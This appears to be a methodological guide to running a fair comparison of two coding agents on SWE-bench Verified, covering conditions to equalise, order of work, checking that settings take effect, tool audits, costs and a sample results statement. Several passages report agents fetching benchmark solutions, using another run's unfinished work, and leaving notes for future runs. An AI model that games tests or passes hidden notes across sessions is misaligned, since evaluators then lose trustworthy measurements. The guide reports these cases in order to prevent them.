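| Model version | Current release and date; DeepSeek must have published the same weights | Recorded | Model name in every reply; repeated practice tasks |
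| Harness | One release each of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with updates off | Equal | Version number in every log |
| Prompt and tools | As shipped, minus OpenCode's web and subagent tools | Equal | First request of a trial with each model |
| Step limit | 300 or 75 | Equal | Number of model calls in each log |
| Time limit | Three hours | Approximate | Share of trials that reach it |
| Reply limit | 64,000 tokens | Approximate | Number of cut-off replies |
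| Context window | 200,000 tokens | Approximate | Longest request; trials that overflow |
| Reasoning effort | Best of three settings for each model in each harness, chosen on practice tasks | Approximate | Reasoning tokens per step |
| Sampling | Each developer's recommended values | Recorded | Values in the outgoing requests |
| Serving | Each developer's own API | Recorded | Endpoint acceptance test, before and after |
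| Container | Same image, 4 processors, 16 GB of memory | Equal | Image fingerprint; trials that run out of memory |
| Repository history | A single commit | Equal | Commit count at the start of each trial |
| Network | The model's address only | Equal | A test connection that should fail |
| Grading | Patch applied in a fresh container | Equal | Reference solution and empty patch |
| Timing | Both models attempt a task within the same hour | Approximate | Timestamps |
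| Setup work | Two days per model | Approximate | Work diary |

The approximate and recorded rows matter most when writing up the result, because any of them could contribute to the gap.

### The order of work

1. **Freeze the versions.** The tester saves the container images, harness releases, prompts and grading code, and records a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Askarbekuly and colleagues did this for their dataset and scoring code before their first run. Harnesses change quickly, and Liu and Han's main Claude Code runs used releases from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280.
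2. **Test the workspaces.** The reference solution should pass every task, and an empty patch should fail every task. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which sets standards for converting benchmarks to a common format, requires a written explanation for each task whose reference solution fails. It also requires a test that the converted benchmark gives statistically the same scores as the original.
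3. **Run a pilot.** The tester uses 30 practice tasks to find faults and the other 60 to compare effort settings. Both models get three settings, so neither has more chances of a lucky score.
4. **Choose the settings.** For each model and harness, the tester takes the setting with the highest pilot score, or the cheaper one if two are within 3 points. Nothing changes after this.
5. **Fix the analysis.** The main result will be the average lead over both harnesses at 300 steps. The leads in each harness and at 75 steps are secondary and get a correction for multiple comparisons. The tester also sets an equivalence bound, here 3 points, and decides which crashes count as infrastructure faults.
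6. **Interleave the runs.** The tasks go in random order, and the two models take turns going first. If the money runs out, the finished tasks are still a fair sample. Liu and Han drew a random order in advance for Claude Opus 5.5 on their larger task set, where all three harnesses completed only 391 of 447 tasks.
7. **Grade the saved patches.** The grading script doesn't receive the name of the model.
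8. **Audit the logs.** The tester goes through the last column of the conditions table before looking at any scores.
9. **Report.** The tester publishes the scores, the result of every trial, the logs, and the conditions table with the values that actually applied.

Writing predictions down in advance also lets readers see which ones failed. Before their second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues predicted that Codex's solutions would transfer poorly to new data, but apart from one serious mistake, they transferred better than Claude's. The team also reports that the two agents ran on different days, so it couldn't rule out an effect of timing. Interleaving the runs would have prevented this problem.

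Trials also have to stay separate. In the same project, a Codex run found a Claude run's unfinished solution through a shared Git database, and Claude twice saved notes addressed to future runs. The team then gave each run a new copy of the repository with a single commit and no earlier logs. They discarded the contaminated runs from the second study, published their logs and repeated the runs.

### When a setting doesn't take effect

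The tester writes a setting in a configuration file, the harness puts it in a request, a translation layer may rewrite the request, and the server applies the setting. Any of these programs can drop or change the setting before it reaches the model, without an error message.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found several such faults while running 21,730 trials for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. LiteLLM, a program that translates requests between providers, didn't support GPT-5's reasoning setting at first. The weights and precision served under the same model name could also vary.

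For each setting, the tester therefore needs to record the value in the configuration file, the value in the outgoing request, and some evidence of its effect. Liu and Han used a test prompt to confirm that the server for the Qwen models ignored Claude Code's effort setting. In their logs, reasoning per step differed by only 3 to 6% between Claude Code and OpenCode, which sent no effort setting.

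Extreme values make faults easy to see in other settings as well as effort. With a limit of three steps, a trial should end after three model calls. With a reply limit of 500 tokens, no reply should be longer than that. If compaction works, the input per step should drop sharply when the conversation reaches the chosen length.

Logs also need to record why each trial ended. Hsu and colleagues' OpenCollab framework keeps one file with the assigned conditions, one with every event and one with a summary of each run, all linked by a run number. It uses separate labels for runs in which the agent submitted its work, reached the step limit, used up its tokens, overflowed the context window or had a reply cut off. With labels like these, a script can count the trials that each limit stopped.

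Searching for leaked answers takes more judgment. Hsu and colleagues searched every log for attempts to fetch the benchmark's solutions and tests, then read each hit and counted it only if the model had received the material. They reran most of the affected tasks in new sessions and withdrew or replaced every pass that had used leaked material.

How the tester handles a fault depends on how many trials it affects. Suppose OpenCode put V4.1-Flash's effort setting in a field that DeepSeek's server ignores. All 2,400 of the model's OpenCode trials would have run at the default effort. The tester could rerun them for about $60, or keep them and report that they ran at the default effort. Publishing them as runs at the chosen effort would be wrong even if the scores looked plausible.

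### What existing tools can set and check

Hsu and colleagues audited ten public tools for building, running or evaluating agents. For five conditions, they checked whether a researcher can set a value before the run. The other two conditions concern the records afterwards. "Realized" requires a record of the whole declared setup, with every model call and tool call assigned to an agent. "Compared" also requires the tool to refuse or flag every departure from the declared setup. The table gives the number of tools that meet each condition:

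| Condition | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Tools | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Token budget | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Context policy | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Which agents can contact each other | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Realized | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Compared | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Most of the tools let a researcher choose the model, but only SWE-agent keeps a complete record of what ran. Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the only tool with partial credit for "compared".

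The criteria favour OpenCollab because its developers chose them, and it is the only system that meets all seven. Some are stricter than a comparison of single agents needs. For example, a tool gets full credit for its budget only if it enforces the budget before each model call, as OpenCollab does, and SWE-agent fails the "compared" criterion because it runs only one agent, even though its record is complete. The audit relies on vendor documentation for Claude Code, whose source code is closed. Still, researchers using these tools will usually have to write their own compliance checks. The audit includes neither mini-SWE-agent nor OpenCode, so the tester in this example has to examine both.

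Existing software can do much of the remaining work. According to its *Motivation* page, Harbor runs agents in containers and already supports popular command-line agents and benchmarks. It can also rent containers from cloud companies. Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, so one computer can manage far more trials at once than it has processors. An example in Harbor's documentation runs 32 at once. Liu and Han used Harbor to give each trial its own container, restrict network access, and run the tests after the agent had finished.

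The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's software can run any agent that a researcher wraps in a short Python function. It logs model calls, calculates costs, distributes trials over hundreds of virtual machines and updates a public ranking with a single command. Kapoor and colleagues say this cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. They also used a language model to inspect the logs of four benchmarks and found that one customer-service agent had access to leaked data. They excluded that agent, but they had already paid for its runs. A tester should therefore inspect the pilot logs before starting the main runs.

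Harbor suits this study better because Liu and Han have already used it with the same two harnesses. With either tool, the team still has to decide which effort settings are comparable and whether a result answers its question.

### Two published configuration tables

Feng and colleagues compared models, while Liu and Han mainly compared harnesses. Both papers include a table of settings:

| | Feng and colleagues | Liu and Han |
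|---|---|---|
| Harness | Claude Code 2.1.74 for every run | Three harnesses, with several releases of Claude Code and OpenCode |
| Context | 200,000 tokens | Similar compaction points in two harnesses for the Qwen models; mostly harness defaults for the others |
| Reasoning effort | High where the model's service supports it | High for GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5; defaults for most others |
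| Sampling | Provider defaults | Provider defaults |
| Limit | A fixed number of responses | 300 steps, with varying time limits |
| Network | Disabled | Model's address and a package server |
| Runs per combination | One | One to three |

Feng and colleagues' table is closer to a fair comparison of models, because every model ran in the same release of the same harness. But sampling and serving differed between models, and readers can't tell which models ran at high effort. The limit on responses is also loose, since one response can contain many model calls.

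Liu and Han leave more conditions unequal. Reasoning effort differs between models, time limits and the handling of cut-off replies differ between harnesses, and Claude Code uses a compatibility layer for other developers' models. But their second table lists the main differences between harnesses and the experiment that tested each one, such as the rerun that gave OpenCode more time. Readers can use it to judge whether an unequal condition is likely to matter, which they couldn't do from a list of settings alone. The tester in this example should publish both kinds of table.

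### What it costs

On Liu and Han's larger task set, a trial with V4.1-Flash cost about 0.15 yuan in either harness. After adding the right share of hard tasks and converting at 7 yuan to the dollar, the average is about 2.4 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.39 per trial in both harnesses, but that figure comes from hard tasks only. Using it for all 400 tasks gives:

- V4.1-Flash: 4,800 × $0.024 = about $115
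- Opus 5.5: 4,800 × $0.39 = about $1,870

The model calls therefore cost about $2,000, plus about $175 for the pilot. The estimate for Opus is probably too high. If its cost drops on easier tasks by the same proportion as V4.1-Flash's, its share would be about $830. The trials with a 75-step limit should also cost less, although a higher effort setting could offset these savings. The total excludes containers and staff time.

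Other choices would cost much more. The older Claude Opus 5 averaged $1.65 per trial in Liu and Han's three unmodified Claude Code runs, so 4,800 trials would cost about $7,900. Hsu and colleagues paid $3.27 per trial for GPT-5.6 Luna in mini-SWE-agent on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks. At that rate, 4,800 trials would cost about $15,700.

The study's 9,600 trials would take a little over six days with 32 running at once. This assumes 30 minutes per trial, about the average for Hsu and colleagues' single agent on SWE-bench Pro, for a total of 4,800 hours of container time.

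A smaller study could run each model once in each harness at 300 steps, then rerun 100 of the tasks to measure chance variation. That makes 2,000 trials:

| | Full study | Smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 9,600 | 2,000 |
| Cost of model calls, without the pilot | About $2,000 | About $410 |
| Lead needed for significance in one harness | About 2.7 points | About 3.7 points |
| 75-step result | Separate runs | Estimated from patches saved after each step |
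| Reruns | Two more runs of every task | One rerun of 100 tasks |

The significance figures assume the same flip rates as the earlier 500-task example. The smaller study is good enough if the team expects a lead of about 10 points, as Liu and Han found for these two models, but it loses most of the larger study's power to detect whether the lead differs between the two harnesses. Its 75-step result also assumes that the agents would work the same way under the tighter limit. Dropping one harness would halve the remaining trials, but the team needs both to find out whether the answer depends on the harness, which it also asked.

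### The results statement

With invented scores, the tester could report the result of the full study like this:

> We ran Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with no internet access and a 300-step limit. Averaged over three runs in each of two harnesses, Opus passed 93.1% and DeepSeek passed 84.0%, a lead of 9.1 points (95% interval 6.7 to 11.5). Opus led by 8.2 points in OpenCode and 10.0 in mini-SWE-agent. At 75 steps, its average lead was 12.4 points. Each model ran on its developer's service in December 2026, at effort settings chosen on separate tasks, so differences in serving and reasoning effort may account for part of the lead. The result applies to these two models on this kind of repair work, and we did not test whether it holds in other harnesses.
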